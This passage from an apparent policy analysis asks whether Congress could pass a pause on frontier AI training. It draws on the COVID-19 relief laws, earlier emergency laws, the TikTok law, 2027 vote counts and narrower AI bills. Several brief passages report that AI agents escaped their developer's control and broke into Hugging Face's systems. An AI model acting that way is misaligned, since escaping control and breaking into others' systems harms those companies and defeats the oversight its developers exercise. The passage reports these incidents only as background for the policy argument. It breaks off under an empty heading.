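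The companies could also argue that the pause became irrational once the government stopped trying to end it. In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), Justice Holmes wrote that a law justified by an emergency can lose its force when the emergency is over. But the sponsors justify the pause by the danger of the technology, and leaving a federal office unstaffed would not reduce that danger. A judge would probably ask whether the danger persisted. A long delay might help the companies more in a claim for compensation, because courts treat short restrictions on property differently from indefinite ones.

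The opposite abuse, ending the pause too early, is at least as likely. A president who disliked the moratorium might appoint a loyal secretary, hire a few dozen people, declare the department fully staffed and publish two pages of "clear rules". This is plausible because the Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before new models are released. Opponents could sue, arguing that the rules did not meet the statute's requirements, but they would first have to show that the early end of the pause had harmed them personally, as federal courts require of every plaintiff. A rival company that had obeyed the pause might be able to show this, but a citizen worried about human extinction probably could not.

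Congress could fix most of these problems by redrafting the bill before a vote. It could give the pause a fixed end date that only a new law could extend, or define "fully staffed" as a confirmed secretary and a stated number of technical employees. It could also let an existing agency write the first rules, so that work on them could begin the day the pause took effect.

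## How fast Congress acted on COVID-19 in March 2020

In March 2020, Congress passed three large laws on COVID-19 in 23 days. The last was worth about $2 trillion and included a short ban on some evictions, which makes it a partial precedent for a pause on AI development. Congress often takes two years to pass a law, and even a well-drafted moratorium would achieve little if it took that long, because companies that saw a ban coming could finish many more models before it took effect.

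### Three laws in 23 days

The CDC confirmed the first US case of COVID-19, in Washington State, on January 20, 2020. The health secretary declared a public health emergency on January 31, but Congress approved no money to fight the virus in February. On February 24 the White House asked for $2.5 billion, about half of it new money. Leaders of the House and Senate appropriations committees thought this was too little and negotiated a much larger sum.

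H.R. 6074, a COVID-19 funding bill, became law two days after it was introduced. Its sponsors introduced it on March 4, and the House passed it the same day by 415 votes to 2, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2020). The Congressional Record for March 5 gives the Senate vote as 96 to 1. President Trump signed the bill on March 6, 46 days after the first U.S. case. It provided $8.3 billion for federal agencies, according to the official summary in GovInfo's *Coronavirus Preparedness and Response Supplemental Appropriations Act, 2020* (2020).

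The second bill was H.R. 6201, the Families First Coronavirus Response Act. Representative Nita Lowey, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, introduced it on March 11. It paid for free virus tests, food aid and unemployment offices, and it required many employers to give paid leave. House leaders meant to move at once. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 6201—Families First Coronavirus Response Act* (2020) lists a committee meeting for 11:15 that night. Speaker Nancy Pelosi then spent two days negotiating with Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin. The House recessed at 9:16 a.m. on Friday, March 13, reconvened at 12:11 a.m. on Saturday and then passed the bill 363 to 40, according to the Congressional Record. The Senate agreed on March 18 by 90 to 8 (Congressional Record for that day), and Trump signed the bill within hours, seven days after its introduction and 58 days after the first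 case. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) later estimated its cost at about $192 billion.

The third law was the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security Act, or CARES Act. Mitch McConnell, the Republican Senate majority leader, introduced a first version, S. 3548, on March 19, the date given in Bill Sponsor's *CARES Act* (2020), a page on a bill-tracking website. That version offered $208 billion in loans to major industries. Over the following weekend, Republicans replaced it with a larger package that included a $500 billion loan fund. Democrats thought the fund lacked oversight and wanted more money for hospitals and unemployed workers, so they blocked the Senate from taking up the legislation on March 22 and 23. After more talks with Mnuchin, the Senate passed a further revision 96 to 0 just before midnight on March 25. The House passed it by voice vote on March 27 and Trump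 signed it that afternoon, eight days after McConnell introduced the first version and 67 days after the first case.

Fortune (2020) and most other outlets valued the CARES Act at $2.2 trillion, but the Eno Center for Transportation wrote at the time, in *House Clears $2+ Trillion Coronavirus Aid Package for President's Signature*, that no one knew the total cost. In April, the CBO estimated that the act would add about $1.7 trillion to deficits, less than $2.2 trillion because companies would repay many of the loans.

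Most of the delay came before anyone had introduced a bill. Forty-four days passed between the first case and March 4. A developer could have started and finished the 29-day training run from the first section in that time.

### How the two chambers saved time

A major bill normally goes to a committee, which holds hearings and edits the text before the full chamber debates it. In the Senate, any member can then prolong debate until the majority wins cloture, a vote to end debate that normally needs 60 of the 100 senators. After a senator files for cloture, the Senate must let a full day in session pass before voting, and opponents can then use up to 30 more hours. Leaders may have to go through this process once to take up the bill and again to pass it. A minority can therefore use up more than a week even when it is certain to lose.

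The Senate can skip these steps by unanimous consent. A leader proposes a timetable, and it takes effect if no senator objects. McConnell used this procedure for all three laws. In his request for the CARES Act, printed in the Congressional Record's *Middle Class Health Benefits Tax Repeal Act of 2019* (2020), he asked the Senate to take up the bill immediately and consider only two amendments. A related agreement withdrew the pending cloture motion.

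A single senator can block unanimous consent, so leaders usually win over objectors by promising a vote on an amendment that will probably fail. On March 5, Rand Paul of Kentucky got a vote on his amendment to cut foreign programs to pay for the first law, and lost 81 to 15. On March 18, he got a vote on another amendment, which would have ended the war in Afghanistan, and lost 95 to 3. Under the consent agreements, the amendments to the second and third laws needed 60 votes. Ben Sasse of Nebraska offered an amendment to the CARES Act to stop unemployed workers from receiving more in benefits than they had earned in wages, and it failed on a 48–48 tie (Congressional Record, March 25).

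The House passed the first two bills under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. Both parties' leaders supported the third, the CARES Act, and wanted to pass it by voice vote, in which members call out and the presiding officer judges which side is louder, so that most members could stay at home. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, threatened to demand a roll call. He could also have held up the bill by pointing out that the House lacked the majority of members that the Constitution requires to do business. E&E News' *House sends $2.2T stimulus bill to Trump* describes lawmakers racing back to the Capitol in response. Enough of them came to make up a majority, too few supported Massie's demand, and the House approved the bill without a recorded vote. The Speaker let members state their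 positions in the Congressional Record (2020) afterwards.

The Senate also saved time by reusing an old bill. Article I requires bills for raising revenue to begin in the House, and the CARES Act changed many taxes. The Senate therefore took H.R. 748, which the House had passed in July 2019 to repeal a tax on expensive health insurance, and replaced its text with the CARES Act. The House approved the new version on March 27. An AI moratorium would not raise revenue, so it could begin in either chamber. Its supporters might still want to reuse a bill the House has passed, because once the Senate rewrites it, the House only has to vote to accept the changes.

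Acting this fast required agreement between congressional leaders and the White House. Law360's *Trump Signs $2T COVID-19 Relief Bill Into Law* (2020) reports several days of intense negotiations between the leaders and Mnuchin. Because Mnuchin spoke for the president, members of Congress could be fairly sure that Trump would sign what they agreed. Trump signed each of the three bills within about a day, although the Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to decide.

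### Mistakes in hurried laws

On March 16, Louie Gohmert, a Texas Republican, complained to the House that members had kept receiving different versions of the Families First Act on the day of the vote, according to the Congressional Record. He said he read and annotated one version at about 9 p.m., but a new one appeared just before midnight and the House voted at about 12:30.

The House met that Monday to adopt "corrections" that replaced whole divisions of the bill. Gohmert could have blocked them by objecting, but he chose not to because he thought they improved the bill, and the House adopted them by unanimous consent. At least one of them changed policy. The version the House had passed on Saturday offered up to 12 weeks of leave to people in quarantine and to parents whose children's schools had closed, but the corrected version offered it only to the parents.

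A mistake in a moratorium with prison terms would be more serious. As discussed in the previous section, much could depend on the meaning of "modify" or on whether safety repairs are exempt. Congress could not count on correcting the text by unanimous consent two days later, because any member who opposed the moratorium could object. Supporters would have to get the text right before a crisis began, and they could use bills that have no chance of passing today to do that.

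### The eviction ban in section 4024

Section 4024 of the CARES Act is the part of the three laws most like an AI pause, because it made private owners stop doing something lawful. For 120 days, landlords of covered homes could not go to court to evict a tenant for unpaid rent or charge late fees. They also could not give a tenant notice to leave until the 120 days were over, and then they had to allow at least 30 days. The ban began when Trump signed the act, and no agency had to write rules first. The section contained no penalties, but if a landlord filed a case anyway, the tenant could ask the judge to dismiss it.

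The eviction ban in Section 4024 of the CARES Act covered rental homes in federal housing programs and those with federally backed mortgages. The Urban Institute, a research organization, estimated that these made up about 28 percent of the country's rental homes. Congress thus restricted landlords who already benefited from federal support, and another part of the act let many of them postpone their mortgage payments. Tenants still owed the rent, so landlords could regard the ban as a delay in collecting a debt. Landlords aimed their main lawsuits at state bans and at the CDC's later, much broader order, and Section 4024 never received a serious constitutional test.

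The Sanders-Casar pause is much harsher. It would apply whether or not a developer had received anything from the government, have no fixed end, and expose executives to prison. But Congress could model an AI pause on section 4024. A one-page law could forbid starting or continuing any training run above 10^25 operations for 120 days after it is signed. It could take effect without waiting for a president to staff a new department, and because it would be short, companies would find it harder to argue that they had permanently lost their business. Congress could use the time to write longer-lasting rules.

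A 120-day AI pause could expire before Congress passed a longer one, even if every senator who had voted for it still believed the danger was real. That happened with Section 4024's eviction moratorium, which expired in July 2020 while the pandemic was still spreading. The House had passed a longer and broader ban in May, but the Senate never took it up.

Congress, however, put no end date on the 30-day notice rule, perhaps by oversight, and in 2023 the Colorado Supreme Court held that landlords of covered homes still had to comply. A drafter of a temporary pause should therefore put an end date on every clause meant to expire.

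### Which emergency laws restrained private business

Congress has moved even faster in other crises. The table counts the days from the event that prompted each law to the president's signature. The count starts with the first confirmed US case for the COVID-19 laws. For the others, it starts with Michigan's closure of its banks on February 14, 1933, which spread panic to other states; the attacks of September 11, 2001; or the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers on September 15, 2008.

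| Law | Days to signature | Final House vote | Final Senate vote | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Banking Act, 1933 | 23 | Voice vote | 73–7 | Restrained banks, granted powers |
| Authorization for Use of Military Force, 2001 | 7 | 420–1 | 98–0 | Granted powers |
| Patriot Act, 2001 | 45 | 357–66 | 98–1 | Granted powers |
| Bank rescue, 2008 | 18 | 263–171 | 74–25 | Spent money, granted powers |
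| H.R. 6074, 2020 | 46 | 415–2 | 96–1 | Spent money |
| Families First Act, 2020 | 58 | 363–40 | 90–8 | Spent money, required paid leave |
| CARES Act, 2020 | 67 | Voice vote | 96–0 | Spent money, paused some evictions |
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | 674 | 237–192 | 60–39 | Restrained private business |

Most of the fast laws spent money or gave the executive branch new powers. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened the rules for banks and other financial firms after the 2008 crisis, took almost two years. The bank rescue arose from the same crisis, and many of the same people voted on both laws. But the rescue offered banks money, and Dodd-Frank restricted their business, so the industry lobbied hard against many of its provisions. The comparison suggests that Congress is slow when an organized industry stands to lose, although a complicated regulatory law also takes longer to write.

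The Families First Act, which Congress passed in March 2020, required employers with fewer than 500 workers to provide up to 80 hours of sick pay, and violators faced fines and imprisonment. Congress did much to soften this requirement. According to the summary on congress.gov, *H.R.6201* (2020), the government refunded the cost through tax credits, businesses with fewer than 50 workers could seek an exemption, and the requirement expired at the end of the year.

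Even so, Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin proposed to remove the duty and support workers through state unemployment systems instead. Patty Murray of Washington replied that those systems would be overwhelmed (Congressional Record, *Families First Coronavirus Response Act*, 2020). Senators backed Johnson's amendment 50 to 48, but it failed because they had agreed beforehand that it would need 60 votes. McConnell had advised Republicans who disliked the bill to "gag, and vote for it anyway". Only eight senators opposed the bill, so at least 42 of those who had voted to remove the duty accepted it as part of the package.

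The 1933 law is the main exception. President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country on March 6, two days after taking office, relying on a doubtful reading of a First World War statute. On March 9 Congress approved what he had done and required banks to get the government's permission to reopen. The House debated the bill for about 40 minutes, with hardly any printed copies, and Roosevelt signed it that evening. A national shutdown followed by licensing is very close to what Sanders and Casar propose for AI. The 1933 law also suggests that a president could get around the weak powers described in the first section by ordering a halt on uncertain authority and having Congress ratify it within days.

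However, depositors had been emptying the banks for weeks, and most states had already closed or restricted them. Few sound banks could operate normally until the public trusted them again. The act offered bankers a way to reopen, with a government license that helped restore that trust. AI companies would be in a similar position only if they had all stopped training already and needed the government's approval to win back customers. A company in the middle of a promising training run would see a moratorium as a loss with no benefit.

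### Could Congress move as fast on AI?

The response to COVID-19 shows that neither the Constitution nor congressional rules prevent Congress from passing a moratorium in about a week. The Senate's 60-vote requirement did not slow the first two COVID-19 laws and delayed the third, the CARES Act, by only a few days. The CARES Act also shows that members will accept a restriction on private property as part of a larger bill they want, as they did with section 4024, which they never had to vote on separately. The text of a moratorium could also be much shorter than the CARES Act, which filled hundreds of pages.

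Sceptics will object that Congress acted only after people had begun to die. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, make this case using Dodd-Frank, the federal vaccine program of 2020 and the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They fear that such a response would come too late for AI, because people might be unable to regain control from a system more intelligent than they are. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, and the paper's three examples all fit its thesis. Congress has sometimes acted earlier, as when it paid for repairs to government computers and limited lawsuits over the Y2K bug before 2000, though it knew exactly when that trouble would start.

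The timing of the COVID-19 laws is also more encouraging than the sceptics suggest. The country had recorded about a dozen deaths when the House passed H.R. 6074 and roughly 1,500 when Trump signed the CARES Act, out of what would eventually be more than a million. Members were acting mainly on a forecast, but they had strong reasons to believe it. Hospitals in northern Italy were already full, share prices had fallen by about a third from their February peak, and anyone could follow the rising number of cases from day to day.

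AI has no equivalent of that count. Companies train models in private, and experts disagree about whether a given ability brings catastrophe closer. An incident can still make a danger visible, as this summer's break-ins by AI agents did, but those have so far led to bills and no laws. Congress may not pass a law until an incident hurts many voters directly, and after the worst outcomes that the bill's sponsors fear, there might be no time to pass one.

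Agreement between the parties matters as much as visible harm, and both affected the 2008 financial rescue. On September 29, with the financial system already in crisis, the House rejected the first version by 228 to 205. The Dow Jones index fell 777 points that day, then its largest one-day point loss. The Senate added tax cuts and higher deposit insurance, and on October 3 the House passed the new version with 58 more votes in favor. Fear of a deeper crash and the Senate's additions both won over some members. Supporters of an AI pause would have less to offer in exchange for votes, unless they attached the pause to a spending bill or offered to compensate the affected companies.

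A crisis alone would therefore probably not produce a fast moratorium. The president and the leaders of both parties would also have to want it, or at least prefer it to being blamed for doing nothing. If they did, a short freeze with a fixed end date could become law within days. If the president and the industry opposed it, Dodd-Frank would be the better comparison, and even that law had the president's support.

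## The votes a pause would need in the Congress of 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, but not by enough to enact a moratorium over President Trump's opposition. CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* gives them 260 of the 435 House seats, after a recount in Minnesota, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Republicans have at least 173 House seats, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026), and are favored in the last two, which Louisiana will fill in runoffs on December 12. These counts come from news organizations and are not certified, but a change of a seat or two would make little difference. Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs.

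### From committee to the president's desk

A bill normally starts in a committee, whose chair can kill it by not scheduling a vote. Sanders's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Maria Cantwell of Washington is in line to chair, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). In September she called for strong federal standards and independent testing, which is well short of a pause. If a chair refuses to hold a vote, 218 House members can sign a discharge petition to force a bill to the floor, and the Senate majority leader can put a bill on the calendar without committee approval.

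The bill needs a majority in the House, 60 senators to invoke cloture, and a majority in the Senate's final vote. If the president vetoes it, Congress can enact it with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If he neither signs nor vetoes it in time, it becomes law without his signature, unless Congress's adjournment prevents him from returning it.

| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democratic seats | Republicans needed if Democrats are united |
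|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 260 | None |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate passage | 51 | 56 | None |
| House veto override | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Senate veto override | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed. If 26 House Democrats, a tenth of them, opposed a pause, the other 234 could still pass it, but overriding a veto would take 56 Republicans, about a third of those in the House. If six Democratic senators opposed it, cloture would take ten Republicans and an override would take 17.

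A simple majority of the Senate could end the 60-vote requirement for legislation by reinterpreting the rules, as Democrats did for most nominations in 2013 and Republicans did for Supreme Court nominees in 2017. If the 56 Democrats did this to pass a pause, the bill would then go to Trump, who would presumably veto it. His term lasts until January 20, 2029, about two weeks after this Congress ends. Democrats would probably get no law, and they would lose a protection they will want when they are next in the minority.

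### Why budget reconciliation would not work

Budget reconciliation is a special procedure for bills on taxes and spending. The Senate limits debate on reconciliation bills to 20 hours, so the majority doesn't need cloture. But under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its policy. The Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the objection is valid, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

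A ban on training runs would almost certainly fail this test. In 2021 Democrats tried to use reconciliation to raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the increase would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years, but the parliamentarian advised that it broke the rule. A moratorium would also affect the budget, for example by reducing the companies' tax payments, but that would not be its purpose.

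Drafters have sometimes satisfied the Byrd rule by turning a command into a condition on federal money. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws as a condition on broadband grants. The parliamentarian let a version of it go forward before the Senate struck it. But AI companies could turn down a grant more easily than a state can. Congress could instead tax the computing used in very large training runs. A moderate tax would probably satisfy the rule, but companies might pay it and continue. A tax high enough to stop every run would raise no money, so it would be vulnerable to the same objection as a ban. The president could also veto any reconciliation bill.

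### The annual defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, is a better vehicle. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and members who dislike part of it usually vote for the whole because it authorizes military pay and weapons programs. It often includes laws that have little to do with the armed forces. The Export Control Reform Act, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June, was part of the NDAA that Congress passed in 2018.

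Two years later, the NDAA included the Corporate Transparency Act, which required millions of small companies to report their true owners to the Treasury. Trump vetoed the bill for other reasons, including its plan to rename military bases that honored Confederates. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. So a new restriction on private business can become law through an NDAA even if this president vetoes it.

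However, both parties had already agreed on most of that bill. Its negotiators generally drop anything that could sink it, and in December 2025 they left out another attempt to block state AI laws. Congress also usually finishes the NDAA in December, so the first one the new majorities write would probably not become law until late 2027.

A president who loses a vote can still decline to enforce the law, as Trump did with the Corporate Transparency Act. In March 2025 his Treasury Department announced that it would not enforce the reporting requirement against American companies, and then exempted them by rule. A moratorium enacted over his veto would depend on the same administration to inspect data centers and prosecute executives. Its supporters would want to give someone else, such as state attorneys general, the power to enforce it.

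### Why Democrats might not vote together

Democrats agree that Congress should regulate AI but disagree about whether it should halt development. They are split over recent proposals, with some favoring compromise with Republicans and others much more sweeping rules, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original supporter of the Sanders-Casar bill, wants a pause at the top of the party's agenda on "day 1" (The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). But The Korea Times describes a 100-day agenda focused on the cost of living and investigations of the administration, with early votes on Medicaid and health insurance tax credits.

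Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not backed a pause either. Asked about AI in September, he pointed to Representative Lori Trahan's work on a bipartisan bill about audits and emergency powers, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Party leaders have not settled which committee should handle AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work away from them. The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, has not taken a position on a similar idea, a joint House-Senate committee.

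Even bills milder than a pause have few cosponsors. Trahan's FRONTIER Act had 11 in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and S. 2938, a Senate bill on government testing of AI, had two. These counts understate support, since members often vote for bills they never cosponsored, but few members have taken even this easy step.

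Some new members may help pass a pause. Crowell & Moring mention two from Michigan: William Lawrence, a newly elected representative who called for a pause during his campaign, and Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect who wants to ban superintelligence. A pause would still have to win over Democrats from districts that had voted Republican for years until the latest election, and Democrats cannot reach 60 votes in the Senate without Republicans.

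### What Congress did after the Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its escaped agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, though the FRONTIER Act had been in preparation for some time. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI bills. Two of their colleagues proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency develop guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents.

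On September 12 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied the next day on NBC that AI legislation can't be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Two days later he told reporters that companies could slow down on their own, "but we cannot have a moratorium". The House had only that week left before a recess that would last until after the election.

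Senators did not expect to do much more. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that an AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably also during the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. He made an exception for his own bill, which would require a kill switch controlled by the companies. He planned to bring it up by unanimous consent.

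The lame-duck session has mostly concerned chips. Members of both parties want to add limits on selling advanced chips to China to this year's NDAA, and Lau and colleagues report that Johnson and Jeffries both support the idea. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly to incidents. But in early December Congress still had no consensus on the main contents of an AI safety law, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). More than four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the incident had led to several bills and a caucus, but Congress had not passed a law in response. By comparison, the CARES Act became law in 2020, 67 days after the first US case of COVID-19.

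### Trump's opposition

Trump openly opposes slowing AI down. In September he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in" (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). He sees the industry as critical to global competition and a driver of the stock market, according to the Associated Press.

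His formal policy is similar. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, though it includes some national security measures. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot stop Congress from requiring licenses by statute, but this one suggests he would oppose a bill that combined a pause with federal charters.

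On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord that relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. A company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The signatories included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, all of whom had called for a slowdown that month. The accord leaves room for later regulation, but it gives Republicans a reason to wait to see whether self-policing works.

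Trump does not oppose every restriction on AI, though. His own Commerce Department took Fable 5 away from its users in June, and he wrote in September that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" That claim is doubtful for a general halt to development, because the authorities described in the first section are weak. But it suggests he objects less to federal power over AI than to Congress limiting how he uses it. He might therefore accept a bill that gave his own officials the power to stop dangerous models and let them decide whether to use it.

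### The narrower bills

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a listed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

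The secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger were too urgent to allow it. A final order would last 90 days and require written findings. The secretary could renew it any number of times, but would need new findings each time. A company could therefore face a halt of up to 135 days before the first renewal, slightly longer than the eviction ban in the CARES Act. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, D.C. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones would be crimes, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

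This could stop a training run, which the Fable order did not. But each order would have to name a developer and its models and explain the danger they posed. To halt the industry, the secretary would have to make that case against every leading company and repeat it every 90 days. The evidence would be weakest for a run that had just begun, since nobody could yet test the model. The bill also covers only models above 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders-Casar threshold, and officials could raise the bill's threshold but not lower it.

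The bill would also take some power away from the president. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill passed, an administration that used export controls for that purpose would be breaking the law. Congress could still pass a moratorium later, because one statute cannot prevent Congress from enacting another.

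The bill's greatest political problem is that it would block new state requirements on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, which many Democrats oppose. In their summary, its sponsors name laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, but her Republican coauthor, Jay Obernolte of California, has not agreed to the changes. If she goes ahead without him, she may gain Democratic votes in the House but lose the Republican votes needed for cloture in the Senate.

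The Lieu-Moran bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns after a catastrophic incident. It probably has the best chance of the three bills, because the basic duty costs companies little and Kennedy's version shows Republican interest in the Senate. It is also the least like a pause, because training could continue until something went badly wrong. Developers also could not shut down copies of the weights that someone had downloaded or stolen.

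S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would have the Energy Department set up a testing program within 90 days. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) explains that developers of systems above 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over whatever the department asked for, including model weights and training data. A company could keep training if it cooperated, but if it refused, it could not deploy its system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including options such as nationalization for extreme cases. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

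### China, lost benefits and public opinion

Opponents of a pause most often argue that China would overtake the United States. Johnson gave this as his reason in September. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, made the same argument against the Sanders-Casar bill. It predicted that China would keep developing advanced AI, so the dangers would remain and the United States would lose its lead. It also argued that a ban would delay medical and scientific advances to guard against risks that are still largely speculative.

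To address concerns about China, the sponsors' bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to stop others from building it. Casar compares this with the arms agreements of the Cold War (Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*). But those agreements took years to negotiate, and counting missile silos by satellite was easier than telling what a data center is computing. A pause that began before China had agreed to anything would significantly reduce the American lead if it lasted for years, while a 120-day freeze would reduce it by at most about four months.

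Export controls could reduce that disadvantage, since American companies design the most advanced chips. The administration has weakened its own argument, however. Lau and colleagues cite licensing records showing that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. A president worried mainly about China's progress would have good reason to refuse those licenses, whatever he thought of a pause.

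On lost benefits, Casar promises that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT" (Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). That fairly describes the pause, which would apparently leave released models on sale, though the bill's ban on precursor characteristics might not. It doesn't answer ITIF's point about future models, which might speed up medical research. Supporters think that loss is worth accepting. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said in a statement supporting the bill that the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times). The summer's break-ins are evidence that companies sometimes lose control of their systems, but they don't show how likely such a catastrophe is.

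Polls show that many Americans are uneasy about AI, but they are weaker evidence of support for a ban. In an AP-NORC survey in September, 64 percent thought AI had been developing "too fast", but a person could think so and still prefer safety tests to a halt. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, but the question combined two issues. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, though some may have been thinking about electricity bills. The Future of Life Institute, which favors a pause, asked more directly in 2025. It found that 64 percent of adults opposed developing superhuman AI now, but that figure combines those who want a permanent ban with those who would wait until it is proven safe and controllable.

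A new group called Irreplaceable hopes to turn this unease into votes. It has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, the Associated Press reports. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. The freeze movement faced a similar Congress. Democrats won 269 House seats in the 1982 midterms, and in May 1983 the House voted 278 to 149 for a resolution calling for a mutual and verifiable freeze with the Soviet Union. President Reagan opposed it, and the Republican-controlled Senate set it aside that October by 58 to 40.

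## The TikTok law of 2024, passed within weeks and upheld by the courts

In the spring of 2024, Congress took 50 days to pass the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. It required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, a short-video app with 170 million American users, or lose the US market. The law is probably the closest recent precedent for a moratorium, because Congress acted quickly against a popular technology to prevent a harm that nobody had yet proved, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. President Trump then declined to enforce it for a year.

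### Six years of attempts before the 50 days

Federal officials began to worry about TikTok in 2018, when ByteDance relaunched it in the United States after buying a similar app. They feared that the Chinese government would make ByteDance hand over Americans' data or secretly change which videos Americans saw. In August 2020 Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban transactions with ByteDance, but two federal courts blocked him. He also used a foreign investment law to order ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business. ByteDance sued over that order, and the Biden administration put the case on hold to negotiate.

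The D.C. Circuit opinions by Ginsburg and Srinivasan (2024) describe those talks. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls. In its last offer, in August 2022, it proposed to let the American company Oracle inspect its source code and to let the government shut down the platform in some circumstances. Officials rejected the offer because some data would still reach China and they doubted they could check whether ByteDance was keeping its promises.

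Congress banned TikTok from government devices in December 2022, but broader bills failed. In March 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked for unanimous consent to ban the app, but Senator Rand Paul objected. The RESTRICT Act, which would have let the Commerce Department block technology from six hostile countries, stalled despite White House support, partly because critics thought its wording could apply to ordinary internet users.

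The bill that succeeded was narrower. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *TikTok on the Clock* (2024), sponsors introduced the bill on March 5, 2024, and the committee approved it unanimously two days later, after a classified hearing. TikTok urged its users to call Congress, and the many calls that followed seem to have convinced some members that the app had too much influence. The House passed the bill on March 13 by 352 to 65. Communications Daily's *House Approves TikTok Divestment Bill With Bipartisan 352-65 Vote* (2024) counted 50 Democrats and 15 Republicans against it.

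The bill then sat in the Senate Commerce Committee for more than a month. House leaders revived it by adding a revised version to an aid package for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, which the House passed on April 20. The Senate passed the package 79 to 18 on April 23, and President Biden signed it the next day. The revision gave ByteDance 270 days to find a buyer instead of about six months, which satisfied Maria Cantwell, then the committee's chair. The deadline was January 19, 2025.

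Like the COVID-19 laws, the TikTok law moved fast because the president and both parties' leaders wanted it. It restrained a business instead of spending money, and Congress rarely passes that kind of law so quickly. But the business was foreign, and members had been arguing about it for years.

### How the law worked

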